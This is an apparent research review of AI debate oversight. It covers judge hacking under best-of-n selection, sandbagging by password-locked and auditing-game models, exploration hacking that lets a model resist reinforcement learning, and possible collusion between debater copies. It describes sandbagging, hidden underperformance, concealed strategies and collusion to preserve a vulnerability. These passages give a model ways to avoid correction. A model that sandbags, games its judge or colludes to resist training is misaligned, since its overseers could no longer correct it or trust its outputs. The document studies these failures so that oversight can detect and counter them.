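The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (mathematical proofs that a computer can check). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in one to four of its eight attempts, to leave room for improvement.

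Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the proposer's win rate rose while its accuracy fell, which is a clear case of judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critic, without selecting among its critiques, lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both the programming problems and the proofs. Rebuttals brought further gains on the programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

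The researchers checked whether the extra text alone explained these gains by letting a proposer without a critic think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

Replacing an ordinary critic with a stronger, best-of-10 critic barely changed the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks, and selecting better rebuttals had just as little effect. The pattern was the same across three judges, on 30 questions chosen with looser criteria, and on the programming problems when the judge could reason before answering.

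### Why did better critiques change so little?

The ordinary critic was not making its best case on at least some of the programming problems. Selecting better critiques raised accuracy on five of the ten, because the better ones contained a worked numerical counterexample that the others lacked.

In one of these problems, a program had to compute how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique checked the program's formula on several small networks and concluded that it was right for each, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique checked a network with two arms of one point each, where the formula gives 6, and stated that the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

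The true answer is 5. The walk reaches one of the two end points in a single step and then needs four more steps on average to reach the other. The strong critique found an input on which the program fails, but it miscalculated what the program should have returned. The judge reached the right verdict without noticing the mistake.

The judge could therefore respond to a better critique, so its limits may explain part of the result but not all of it. On another problem, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting the critiques the judge found most convincing reduced accuracy. The researchers had also turned off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money. Critics often raised several false objections in their text before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

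Weak sampling probably matters as well. Under the formula above, a best-of-10 critic uses the most damaging of its 50 critiques only 18% of the time. With stronger selection, the critic would use it more often, but the estimates would depend on a handful of critiques and be noisier. In programming debates with rebuttals, selecting better critiques seemed to help slightly, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell whether the effect was real. Accuracy was also near its ceiling in some settings, so a better critic had little room to improve it.

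The baseline may also have hidden some of the critic's value. The "ordinary" critic's score for each solution was an average over all 50 critiques, so it already drew on far more criticism than a judge would see in one debate. A follow-up comment on the post separated the effect of averaging over more critiques, which helped a lot, from the effect of picking the harshest one, which helped very little except in programming debates with rebuttals.

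The biggest limitation for studying effort is that Arcadia Alignment measured the proposer's accuracy, not the critic's success. Suppose a best-of-10 critic cuts the judge's score for every solution by 0.2. The critic is much more persuasive, but the ranking of the solutions has not changed, so the proposer picks the same ones and its accuracy stays the same. A critic could therefore have a large effort gap and still produce this null result. Researchers could test the critic's success directly with the existing trees of solutions and critiques, by holding the solutions fixed and plotting how the critic's win rate changes with m.

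### Is best-of-n a fair substitute for reinforcement learning?

Researchers disagree about how well best-of-n predicts how reinforcement learning would change a debater. The strongest evidence that it predicts well comes from Gao and colleagues, who plotted the score each method was maximising against a measure of true quality. The curves looked broadly similar, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Arcadia Alignment expects training to follow much the same curve as best-of-n but go further along it, and treats success with best-of-n as necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

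Debate experiments give this view some support. Judges grew more accurate when Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive speeches. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen and colleagues, reports that training debaters to win also made judges more accurate. In preliminary work, NYU's Alignment Research Group varied debaters' skill through both best-of-n and training, and found that judges did better with stronger debaters. But the same improvement appeared in comparison set-ups without debate's distinctive features, so it may have little to do with debate itself.

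The main objection is that training can change a model far more than sampling can. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* matches reinforcement learning with a divergence limit of Δ nats to best-of-n with n = e^Δ. A limit of 20 nats would correspond to about 485 million samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues caution that divergence is a poor way to compare the strength of the two methods, since a model's wording can change a great deal without affecting its score. Even so, no overseer could feasibly draw that many samples.

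In training, a debater can also apply what it learned on one question to the next, whereas best-of-n starts afresh each time. The debater could learn a trick that fools the judge on every topic, which Arcadia Alignment acknowledges its method cannot detect. It could also learn a style of criticism that works on every topic. Best-of-n may therefore understate both how well a debater could argue and how much it could exploit its judge.

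### Separating better arguments from judge hacking

Gao and colleagues measured how far selection can exploit a scorer's mistakes by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. They then chose answers with a small model and scored them with the large one. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. It rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the small model's own score keeps climbing. They fitted this curve on samples of up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

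Overseers who plot only the selecting judge's score could mistake a rising curve for evidence of a large effort gap when the arguments are getting worse. If a second judge's curve flattens or falls while the selecting judge's keeps rising, the additional wins probably come from judge hacking. But two judges can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't rule out judge hacking.

Overseers therefore have to compare the kept speech with an ordinary one to see what it adds. If it wins by naming an input on which the program fails, and a test confirms the failure, then the debater could make an objection that the judge needed but did not normally get. If it makes the same points in more confident language, the uplift reflects the judge's weakness rather than the debater's lack of effort.

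## Can further training bring out arguments the debater withheld?

Repeated sampling misses arguments that a debater almost never makes. Training can bring out some of them by changing how the debater behaves. For example, if a critic can find a certain kind of bug but hardly ever mentions one, training it on a few good critiques may be enough to make it mention such bugs routinely.

### Training a copy of the debater

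To set up a fine-tuning baseline, overseers copy the debater and train the copy further. In supervised fine-tuning, the copy learns to imitate demonstrations, which are strong speeches by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own speeches and is rewarded for good ones. The original and the copy then separately debate questions that neither saw in training, each arguing the same side against the same opponent and before the same judge. Overseers plot the copy's win rate against the amount of training.

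A single critique of a sorting program contains very little information about how to find bugs in a payroll program. If imitating that critique makes the copy much better at criticising unfamiliar programs, the copy probably had most of the skill already. If its win rate instead climbs slowly over thousands of examples, the copy is more likely to be learning something new.

Both inferences can be wrong. A sudden jump on held-out debates may come from judge hacking, because one demonstration is enough to teach a critic to write at length or sound certain. Kenton and colleagues concluded from their training runs that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does.

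Training can also improve a debater that wasn't concealing anything, by making it worse at following its prompt. *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* describes models that underperformed because their system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) told them to. Training raised their scores, but only because it broadly weakened their ability to follow system prompts. A critic whose prompt asks for brevity might improve for the same reason.

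The source of the demonstrations also matters. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning imitates whatever its examples contain, whether they came from people, a search procedure or a filter based on reward. If a stronger model wrote the critiques used for training, the trained copy may have learned its arguments from them. If the demonstrations never include the decisive kind of argument, supervised training has no direct way to find it.

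A slow climb is no easier to interpret. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) disputes the view, which it says many researchers now hold, that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour solutions it could already reach. After a stronger model was shown a weaker model's wrong drafts during training, it solved more competition mathematics problems, even when every model had many attempts. The paper calls this an expansion of the model's ability, but also says that the drafts brought out dormant reasoning. If one result fits both descriptions, the boundary between hidden and new ability is partly a matter of definition.

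### Models with a known hidden ability

To measure how much training it takes to uncover a hidden ability, researchers need a model that certainly has one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by training them on two versions of each problem x:

(x, weak answer) and (password + x + password, strong answer).

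The model imitates a much weaker one unless it is given the password. Its full performance with the password gives researchers an upper limit for comparison. They then tried to recover that performance without using the password.

One good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. The ability was equally hidden in both cases, so the number of demonstrations needed depends on the task as well as on the hidden ability.

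One of the tasks closely resembles a debate critic's job. Greenblatt and colleagues had GPT-4 put mistakes into 3,726 correct programs and explain each one. The locked model then had to say what was wrong, and it succeeded if its critique was close enough in meaning to GPT-4's explanation. Training on a few reference critiques improved the model a lot, but even with many more it stayed well below its ceiling. Training on critiques written by the researchers' own strong model instead brought it very close to that ceiling. An overseer with only the reference critiques would have underestimated what the model could do.

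Some of the password-locked models had a different password for each subject. Training on demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked the others too, though less consistently on multiple-choice questions.

When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their full ability, no matter how many demonstrations they were trained on. An overseer who can write only mediocre critiques similarly has only weak demonstrations to offer.

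Reinforcement learning can sometimes recover hidden performance without demonstrations. In one method, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques, provided the locked model already gave enough correct answers to learn from. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that rarely succeeded. A model locked to produce random text never learned. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations helped a lot, because they gave the model some successes to learn from.

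Password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock because their makers had recently trained them to do the task well. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that ordinary underperformance may take more examples to correct than deliberate sandbagging, since good answers may be less accessible to the model. A critic that is careless rather than sandbagging could therefore improve slowly and appear to be learning a new skill.

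Small training runs also give noisy results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared full fine-tuning on four, eight and sixteen demonstrations, with five trials each, and the results varied less with more demonstrations. Overseers who train on a handful of examples should repeat the run before drawing strong conclusions from it.

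### A blinded test

Unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, an overseer doesn't know which models are hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could find out. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team built models, some with password locks, and the blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made them.

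A model counted as a sandbagger if the password raised its score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more. The other models were benign, but the red team could make them look suspicious by giving them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-argument.

The study covers ten models, five in each of the teams' two games. In the practice game, the red team made little effort to deceive. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, grew moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the benign models.

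The final game was much harder. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on a wide range of tests. Oak, built from the same large model, sandbagged only on computer-security challenges that required tools. Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It then had 80 more hours when it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was, after each phase, that each model was sandbagging.

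| Model | Actual behaviour | Estimate without training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team was right only about Oak. It recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Cedar had learned to copy a real weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked natural. Changing the prompt often raised the benign models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. Probes pointed to Cedar, but the team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

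With training, the team was right about two of the five models, Cedar and Maple, which is still worse than guessing. The estimates may be exaggerated, because winning required an estimate of at least 90% for every sandbagger and at most 50% for every benign model.

Even so, training was the most useful method. For each test, the team took one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a problem, trained the model on it many times and kept the version whose score had risen most. Cedar improved greatly on the tests where it had been sandbagging, and always ended with a higher score than it reached with its password.

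Training led the team to drop a correct suspicion that Oak was sandbagging. The team had trained Oak on reasoning and programming problems and seen no improvement on the security challenges. It ran out of time before it could train Oak on those challenges directly. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The claim that one demonstration unlocks every sandbagger therefore depends partly on a run made after everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

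The size of a gain can also mislead. Oak's password raised its score on those challenges by only 13 points, so treating the whole 35-point gain as hidden ability would overestimate the sandbagging by a factor of almost three.

### Benign models improve too

Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, but the blue team still suspected Baobab. The team's trusted reference, an 8-billion-parameter model, gained 10 points on reasoning problems. Part of these gains may be luck, as with best-of-n, because the team kept the highest-scoring version from each training run. Overseers should test that version on new questions.

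On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. A debater could likewise learn a routine that beats one particular opponent. Overseers can guard against this by training the copy against one opponent and testing both the copy and the original against another.

Giving the same training to a trusted critic of similar ability would also help, as a control. Suppose the suspect critic's win rate rises from 30% to 48% and the trusted critic's rises from 30% to 40%. The suspect then gained only 8 points more than the control. But overseers rarely have a trusted model of equal ability. In the auditing game, the reference model was much weaker than most of the models under test, and the benign models benefited from different prompts and demonstrations than it did.

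Other kinds of training did worse. After training on one test, Cedar improved on others, but so did the benign reference model. Oak did not improve on the other tests. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had exposed some sandbaggers in earlier studies, but here it improved none of the models and lowered most scores.

After the game, the researchers also tried adding noise to the models' weights and building new tools to inspect their internal activity. Some results looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that they are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with these methods, because the people using them already knew the answers.

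They recommend that developers use training to remove sandbagging without first trying to prove that it exists. This partly suits debate, because a developer who gets a better critic can use it right away. But the developer would still need to know whether the old critic had sandbagged, both to decide which past verdicts to reopen and because a model that conceals flaws on purpose is dangerous in other jobs.

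### How quickly does a model learn to hold back?

Overseers can also train a copy of the debater to show the fault they suspect. A model that already has the fault should learn to show it faster than one that does not. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answer. One, for example, left out obvious risks in a user's plan. Ten kinds of unusual prompt failed to separate these models from harmless controls.

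The researchers then trained both groups on 450 blatant examples of each fault but let the training change only 5% of the weights. In every case, the model with the hidden fault ended up showing it more strongly than its control. This result depended on how many weights could change. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, the control learned the fault about as well.

They also tried the method on existing models, using the ratio

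R = (score after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code it did not run. When training could change 5% of the trainable weights, R was 0.64 for this behavior. R was 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in the model.

To test a debate critic, an overseer could plant obvious bugs in programs, write critiques that overlook them, and measure how quickly a copy of the critic learns to overlook them too. The overseer would not need to know about the bugs in real programs. But the fault in the study that most resembles low effort was the hardest to detect. The "lazy" model completed only some items on a list, as a careless critic might check only some of a program's functions. When training could change only 5% of the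 weights, all five models struggled to learn this fault, including the one that already had it. The lazy model differed most from its control when training could change 10 to 50% of the weights, compared with 3 to 10% for most other faults. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is unknown.

### A critic trained on the right answers

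Kenton and colleagues ran the closest experiment on actual debaters. In their main runs, the critic's reward stopped rising early, so they tested whether it could do better. They froze the proposer, which kept its solutions to mathematics problems at the same level, and trained only the critic, this time with access to the correct answers.

The training had two versions. In B-judge, the critic earned a reward when its own assessment of the solution was right. In B-convince, it earned one for persuading the usual AI judge to reach the right verdict, which meant supporting correct solutions and opposing wrong ones.

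The B-judge critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, including on problems it had not trained on. The B-convince critic improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the model could recognise wrong solutions but could not easily turn that ability into correct verdicts. They suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to give a clear signal or too resistant to changing its verdicts, but they did not test these explanations or study the critiques in detail.

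A judge that is hard to persuade could slow learning considerably. Suppose that naming a real error raises the chance of each correct vote from 50% to only 55%. With eight votes per debate, chance alone moves the reward by about 18 percentage points from one debate to the next, so it takes many debates for a 5-point benefit to stand out. The critic's reward could therefore climb slowly even if the critic had known about the errors from the start.

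The experiment does not show that the critic in the main runs was holding back. Kenton and colleagues warn that the rewards are not comparable, because the critic's task was different each time. If 75% of solutions are correct and the judge never makes a mistake, an ordinary debate critic can get an average reward of at most 0.25, since it is rewarded only when the judge rejects a solution. A perfect B-judge or B-convince critic would get 1. An ordinary critic whose reward levels off at 0.25 may therefore already be performing as well as possible.

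### Knowing a flaw, stating it and persuading with it

A critic can also recognise that a solution is wrong without knowing where the flaw is. In these experiments a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct, so the critic could solve the problem itself and compare answers. That would be enough to succeed as a B-judge critic, but the critic would have nothing to say about the proposer's reasoning.

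Suppose a critic reviews 100 flawed solutions. After training as a classifier, it marks 90 of them as wrong. After training to explain its assessments, it correctly locates the flaw in 70 of those 90. In ordinary debates, it names the flaw in only 50 of those 70, and the judge rejects 40 of those 50 solutions and accepts all the rest.

In 20 cases, the critic could have named the flaw but did not. Only these are candidates for withheld arguments, and even they may include flaws that the critic learned to find during training. In another 20 cases, the critic could detect that something was wrong but could not name the flaw. In 10 more, it named the flaw but still lost.

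B-judge measures whether the critic knows that a solution is wrong. The critique task of Greenblatt and colleagues measures whether a model can state the flaw, because it compares the critique with a known explanation and doesn't require persuading a judge. B-convince measures whether the critic can bring a judge to the right verdict. The effort gap compares only win rates, so training that closes it might have taught the critic to name more flaws or to argue more persuasively about the ones it already named. To tell which, overseers would need to run all three tests on the same critic and solutions.

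### Training when nobody has the answers

Each of these tests relied on correct answers, good demonstrations or flaws the researchers had planted. Developers use debate when they lack these, because if they could label the answers reliably, they could train the proposer on the labels directly. They can still reward a critic for winning, but then the judge's errors become part of the reward.

Research on weak supervision looks for better ways to use unreliable labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates when a weak teacher's labels deserve trust, so developers can improve the data before training a stronger model on it. It also surveys other approaches, such as combining several teachers or passing labels along a chain of increasingly capable models, and notes that many of them need repeated queries or complicated procedures. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method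 meant to bring out a model's abilities without human labels.

These methods are promising for a debater that is merely careless. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that their locked models outperformed Llama 7B because its mistakes were hard to imitate exactly. A debater that sandbags on purpose might make the effort to copy those mistakes.

Changing a model's internal activity directly may require fewer labels. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that such changes recovered as much hidden ability as fine-tuning did in password-locked models, and that a change fitted on one dataset also worked on another. But changes that worked on models trained to underperform did not work on models prompted to underperform, so overseers would have to know which kind of sandbagging they faced.

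Developers could instead train the critic on questions with known answers and hope that the improvement carries over to other questions. The evidence is mixed. In the password experiments, training on one subject generally unlocked the others, but training Oak on reasoning problems did not improve its performance on security challenges. This is likely because Greenblatt and colleagues had locked their models on every subject, so demonstrations in any subject helped remove a lock, while Oak had no lock on reasoning problems to remove.

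A critic that holds back only on real security code would be like Oak. It could find every planted bug in its practice programs, where it hides nothing, and still not report the real ones. Overseers would see its win rate on the real code stay the same, as they would if the code had no bugs.

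## How can a debater that holds back keep doing so through reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning rewards only the arguments a debater makes, so a debater that avoids an argument consistently enough can still be avoiding it at the end of a long training run.

### What an update does

Developers commonly do this training with policy-gradient methods. The debater writes N speeches y₁ to y_N on the same prompt, a judge scores them, and training moves the model's weights in the direction

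(1/N) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ).

Here π(yᵢ) is the probability that the debater writes speech yᵢ, and ∇log π(yᵢ) is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better speech i did than expected. Training makes a speech more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The sum has no term for a speech the debater did not write.

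In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular version of the method, the advantage compares a speech with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose a critic writes eight speeches about a program that leaks customers' passwords. None of them mentions the leak, and the judge gives each a reward of 0.25. The mean is also 0.25, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the critic. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and here only that penalty has any effect.

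Now suppose one of the eight speeches mentions the leak and earns 0.75. The mean rises to about 0.31, and the standard deviation is about 0.17. The speech that mentions the leak gets an advantage of about 2.6, and the other seven get about −0.4 each.

With a real judge, eight speeches that all omit the leak will rarely earn exactly the same reward. Training then reinforces the speeches that scored higher through better wording or luck, but none of them mentions the leak. The critic might still learn to mention it if training on other programs makes it more thorough in general.

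An argument also has to be extremely rare to never come up during a long training run. If the critic mentions the leak in one speech out of 10,000, the objection will appear about ten times in 100,000 speeches on such programs, and the effect of training depends heavily on what happens those ten times.

### Does exploration hacking have to be deliberate?

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues use the title term only for a model that alters its exploration strategically. Their formal definition requires that, on some non-negligible share of the training prompts, the model almost never produces the behaviour that developers want to reinforce. The model must also be capable of that behaviour, meaning that a similar prompt or a small change to its weights would bring it out. A critic that would still miss a flaw, whether given a similar prompt or a small weight change, is therefore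 not exploration hacking.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any unwanted behaviour that preserves itself during reinforcement learning, even if the model does not know it is in training. A critic that habitually approves programs counts, as long as the habit survives. This definition suits overseers better because they can observe that low effort has survived training long before they can establish why.

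The reward curve may not show that a critic is holding back. It stays flat if the critic avoids every good objection, but the critic could also learn to win more often by complaining about slow code while never mentioning a password leak. Its rewards would then rise, and the training run would look successful.

### Five stages at which correction can fail

Brown and colleagues divide the process that removes an unwanted behaviour into five stages: opportunity, failed execution, reward change, policy update and generalisation. The behaviour can survive if any stage fails. Ordinary flaws in the training set-up can cause a failure at any of the five. Exploration hacking is the special case in which the model deliberately causes or worsens the failure.

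Training can correct a critic's silence about security holes only on programs that have them. If the critic writes 100,000 critiques during training and 2,000 concern such programs, there are at most 2,000 chances to correct it. The number may be small because the developer collected few insecure programs. Overseers can count the training debates on each topic and plant flaws where there are too few. This is harder if the critic holds back under a condition that nobody has thought of. Brown and colleagues give the example of a model that sandbags only when it believes the year is 2027 or later, which developers could expose by varying the apparent date.

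Training can correct a critic that holds back only if the critic sometimes fails to do so. If it names the flaw in 1% of the 2,000 critiques, training has 20 examples to reinforce. Slips are more common when holding back is difficult. On a multiple-choice test, a model can always answer "A" without working anything out, but to choose a wrong answer on purpose it has to work out the right one, and it might reveal it. Similarly, a critic can approve every program with little risk of slipping, while one that invents a harmless objection has to avoid mentioning the real flaw. A critic that is merely agreeable may also approve everything, just as consistently as one that holds back on purpose.

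Overseers can estimate the slip rate by sampling many critiques of programs with known holes. They can also look for speeches in which the critic reveals why it is holding back. But Brown and colleagues point out that penalising clumsy concealment during training may make the concealment subtler instead of removing it.

**Reward change.** A slip must alter the reward. If the judge understands the objection in only half of the 20 critiques, ten examples remain. Brown and colleagues summarise this stage as the covariance between the reward and the tendency to hold back. For a critic that either omits an objection or includes it, the covariance is

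q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀),

where q is the probability of omitting it, r₁ is the average reward for speeches that omit it and r₀ is the average for speeches that include it. With q = 0.99, r₁ = 0.25 and r₀ = 0.75, the result is about −0.005. If the critic omitted the objection only 90% of the time, the result would be −0.045, about nine times as large. The pressure to change can therefore be weak because the critic rarely slips, because the judge barely rewards the slip, or both.

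To measure r₀ − r₁ without waiting for the critic to slip, overseers can write the missing objection themselves, insert it into the critic's speech and see how the judge's votes change. A small difference may have an innocent cause. A critic that already wins almost every debate by writing at length, as in the preliminary Google DeepMind runs, has little more reward to gain from a sound objection.

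**Policy update.** Reinforcement learning can stop a debater from holding back only if differences in reward change the model's weights, and coarse rewards can prevent this. If a critic wins 2% of its debates and receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, 85% of its groups of eight debates will contain no wins and produce no update. Larger groups would help. Many training methods also use clipping, which limits how far the weights can move in one step, so a single excellent speech may have little effect. In a long debate, the verdict comes only at the end, so training may not identify which paragraphs earned it.

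Here overseers can record how many groups have identical rewards. They can also compare the probability the model assigns to a hand-written objection before and after an update. If the judge rewards the objection but its probability does not rise, the fault lies at this stage.

The critic may fail to generalise from the critiques that were rewarded. If all ten concern one kind of security hole, it may learn to report only that kind. Overseers can test for this with planted flaws on topics that training did not cover. Brown and colleagues traced their debaters' persistent underperformance to a failure to generalise, after finding that improvement on some topics had stopped carrying over to others.

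They do not expect such a diagnosis to be easy. Theirs took a long time, even though they had planted the fault themselves and could control how often it came up in training. An overseer who suspects a debater of holding back would have neither advantage.

### Models that resisted training

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model can keep underperforming through reinforcement learning. They made versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, underperform on chosen tasks, and then trained them with GRPO to do well on those tasks. The tasks were general programming, writing fast code for graphics processors, and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. On some tasks, the model underperformed only when the prompt contained a sign that it was being tested.

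| Task | How the model underperformed | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics-processor code | Followed a prompt without examples | Recovered fully within 100 steps |
| Graphics-processor code | Trained to underperform | Stayed well below its ability for over 500 steps |
| Biosecurity questions | Chose any wrong answer | Rose from 25% to over 50% correct |
| Biosecurity questions | Chose the shortest answer | Stayed flat |
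| Programming | Only when it saw a sign of testing, lightly trained | Rose to two or three times its starting score |
| Programming | Only when it saw a sign of testing, heavily trained | Stayed flat |
| Biosecurity questions with a search tool | Only when it saw a sign of testing | Accuracy fell |

A flat curve can be misleading, as it was for the heavily trained programming model. Before reinforcement learning, such a model passed about 65% of test cases on ordinary tasks and about 20% when it saw the sign. Its score on ordinary tasks stayed high throughout reinforcement learning, so it had not lost the ability.

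A model can sandbag biosecurity questions by always picking the shortest answer. It then gives the same answer on every attempt at a question, so all its attempts earn the same reward, whether that answer is right or wrong, and the advantages are zero. A model that instead picks among the wrong answers varies its choice and sometimes picks the right one by mistake, and training can reinforce that choice.

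Jang and colleagues favour this explanation, but it may be incomplete. The model that chose the shortest answer followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the other model. If its lapses were independent, 59% of its groups of four would have contained at least one. Its rule also never required it to think about the right answer, which may have made it less likely to give that answer by accident.

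The researchers also found that models resisted training less easily when rewards were finer-grained. A program can pass some tests and fail others, so several attempts at the same task often earn different rewards. A judge's vote share in a debate can also take many values, but some of its variation is due to chance. Equally poor speeches will receive different shares of eight votes, and those differences contain no information about the missing rebuttal.

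In the password experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, reinforcement learning often recovered hidden abilities. The models in those experiments imitated a weaker model, while the models here followed deliberate strategies and reasoned about them. The studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

The results also cannot show how likely resistance is in practice. *Exploration Hacking* covers one family of models and one implementation of GRPO, and none of its tasks was a debate. Producing reliable resistance took careful design and many attempts.

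### How the resistant models fared against countermeasures

The simplest countermeasure was supervised fine-tuning on correct examples. Ten steps raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions with a search tool from 80% to 98% when the sign of testing was present. On the programming tasks, both the lightly and the heavily trained models recovered within about 100 steps of training on solutions from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Supervised training works here because the data contains the correct answer even if the model would never have produced it.

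For a debate critic, the equivalent would be good critiques from a smaller model the developers trust. Jang and colleagues warn that relying on such examples is optimistic for the hardest tasks, where developers use reinforcement learning because they have no good examples.

Another method added random noise to the trained weights. On ordinary programming tasks, accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. When the sign of testing was present, accuracy rose at moderate noise levels before collapsing. An overseer could treat such a rise as a warning, because noise should not normally improve a model that is already performing as well as it can.

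Monitoring also worked. The researchers asked another model, GPT-5-mini, to rate how suspicious each answer looked, and its ratings reliably distinguished the resistant programming model from smaller, less able models, even when it saw only the code and a short justification. But the resistant models reasoned openly about underperforming, and the researchers expect that future models could conceal their strategies better.

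### Do current models limit their exploration?

Jang and colleagues also tested leading models that nobody had trained to resist, using three levels of information. At the lowest level, a model learned only that it was in reinforcement learning and that training would reinforce high-scoring answers. The middle level added encouragement to think about the consequences, and the highest supplied a reason or strategy for underperforming. In one test, the model had to find all this by reading files.

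An AI judge counted a response as exploration hacking only if the model underperformed mainly to avoid a change to its weights. It put refusals and wrong answers given for safety reasons in separate categories. The table shows the average rates across models.

| Test | Least information | More information | Most information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| Virology questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
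| Choosing a filter for harmful content, with a persona hostile to AI safety measures | 1.7% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Virology questions, with the information in files | 17.9% | 18.8% | 23.3% |

Results varied widely around the averages. When the prompt gave the most information, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of Gemini's apparent exploration hacking in the filter test was explicit role-play. Newer models have since replaced both, and the rates may not hold for them.

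The high rates in the last row are the most worrying because an AI agent could plausibly come across files about its own training. The researchers suggest that models engage more readily with information they find themselves. The amount of information seems to have mattered less. Each of the twelve models took this test 20 times at each level, so the difference between 17.9% and 23.3% is 13 responses out of 240.

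Many models reasoned about the training but then answered normally. Occasional underperformance would also be a poor defence against training. If a critic withheld an objection 23.3% of the time, all eight speeches in a group would omit it only about once in 115,000 groups. To keep withholding it through training, the critic would have to do so far more consistently than these models underperformed on average.

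### Would two debaters collude?

A critic can hold back without the proposer's help. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes critics that "put very low probability on pointing out useful critiques", which is enough to undermine oversight. Collusion matters when either debater could expose the flaw, or when each keeps quiet because it expects the other to do the same.

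One reason to expect collusion is that in self-play both debaters have the same weights. If the model has a lasting aim of its own, such as preserving a vulnerability that it could exploit later, both copies are likely to share it. They may not need to communicate, because each can predict the other's behaviour by considering what it would do itself. They could also exchange hidden signals, though an overseer might notice and penalise these. Debaters built on different models could also collude if they inferred that their aims were similar.

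The argument that the debaters won't keep holding back relies on the constant-sum reward, under which a critic that breaks the agreement gains at the proposer's expense. Training will then strengthen the habit of exposing flaws, and this changes both copies because they share weights.

Extra reward may not lead a debater to break an agreement with its copy to hold back, because a model that wants to preserve the vulnerability may not care about reward. Training can reinforce a breach only after it happens, so if neither copy ever breaks the agreement, there is no breach to reinforce. Brown and colleagues therefore expect the outcome to depend heavily on how often the debaters break the agreement, unless generalisation fails for some other reason.

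Two debaters with the same weights may still have different aims. One is prompted to defend the program and the other to attack it, and a model that takes its goals from its prompt has no reason to protect its opponent. Brown and colleagues consider this likely for models that follow instructions closely, but add that exploration hacking is much less of a concern in such models anyway.

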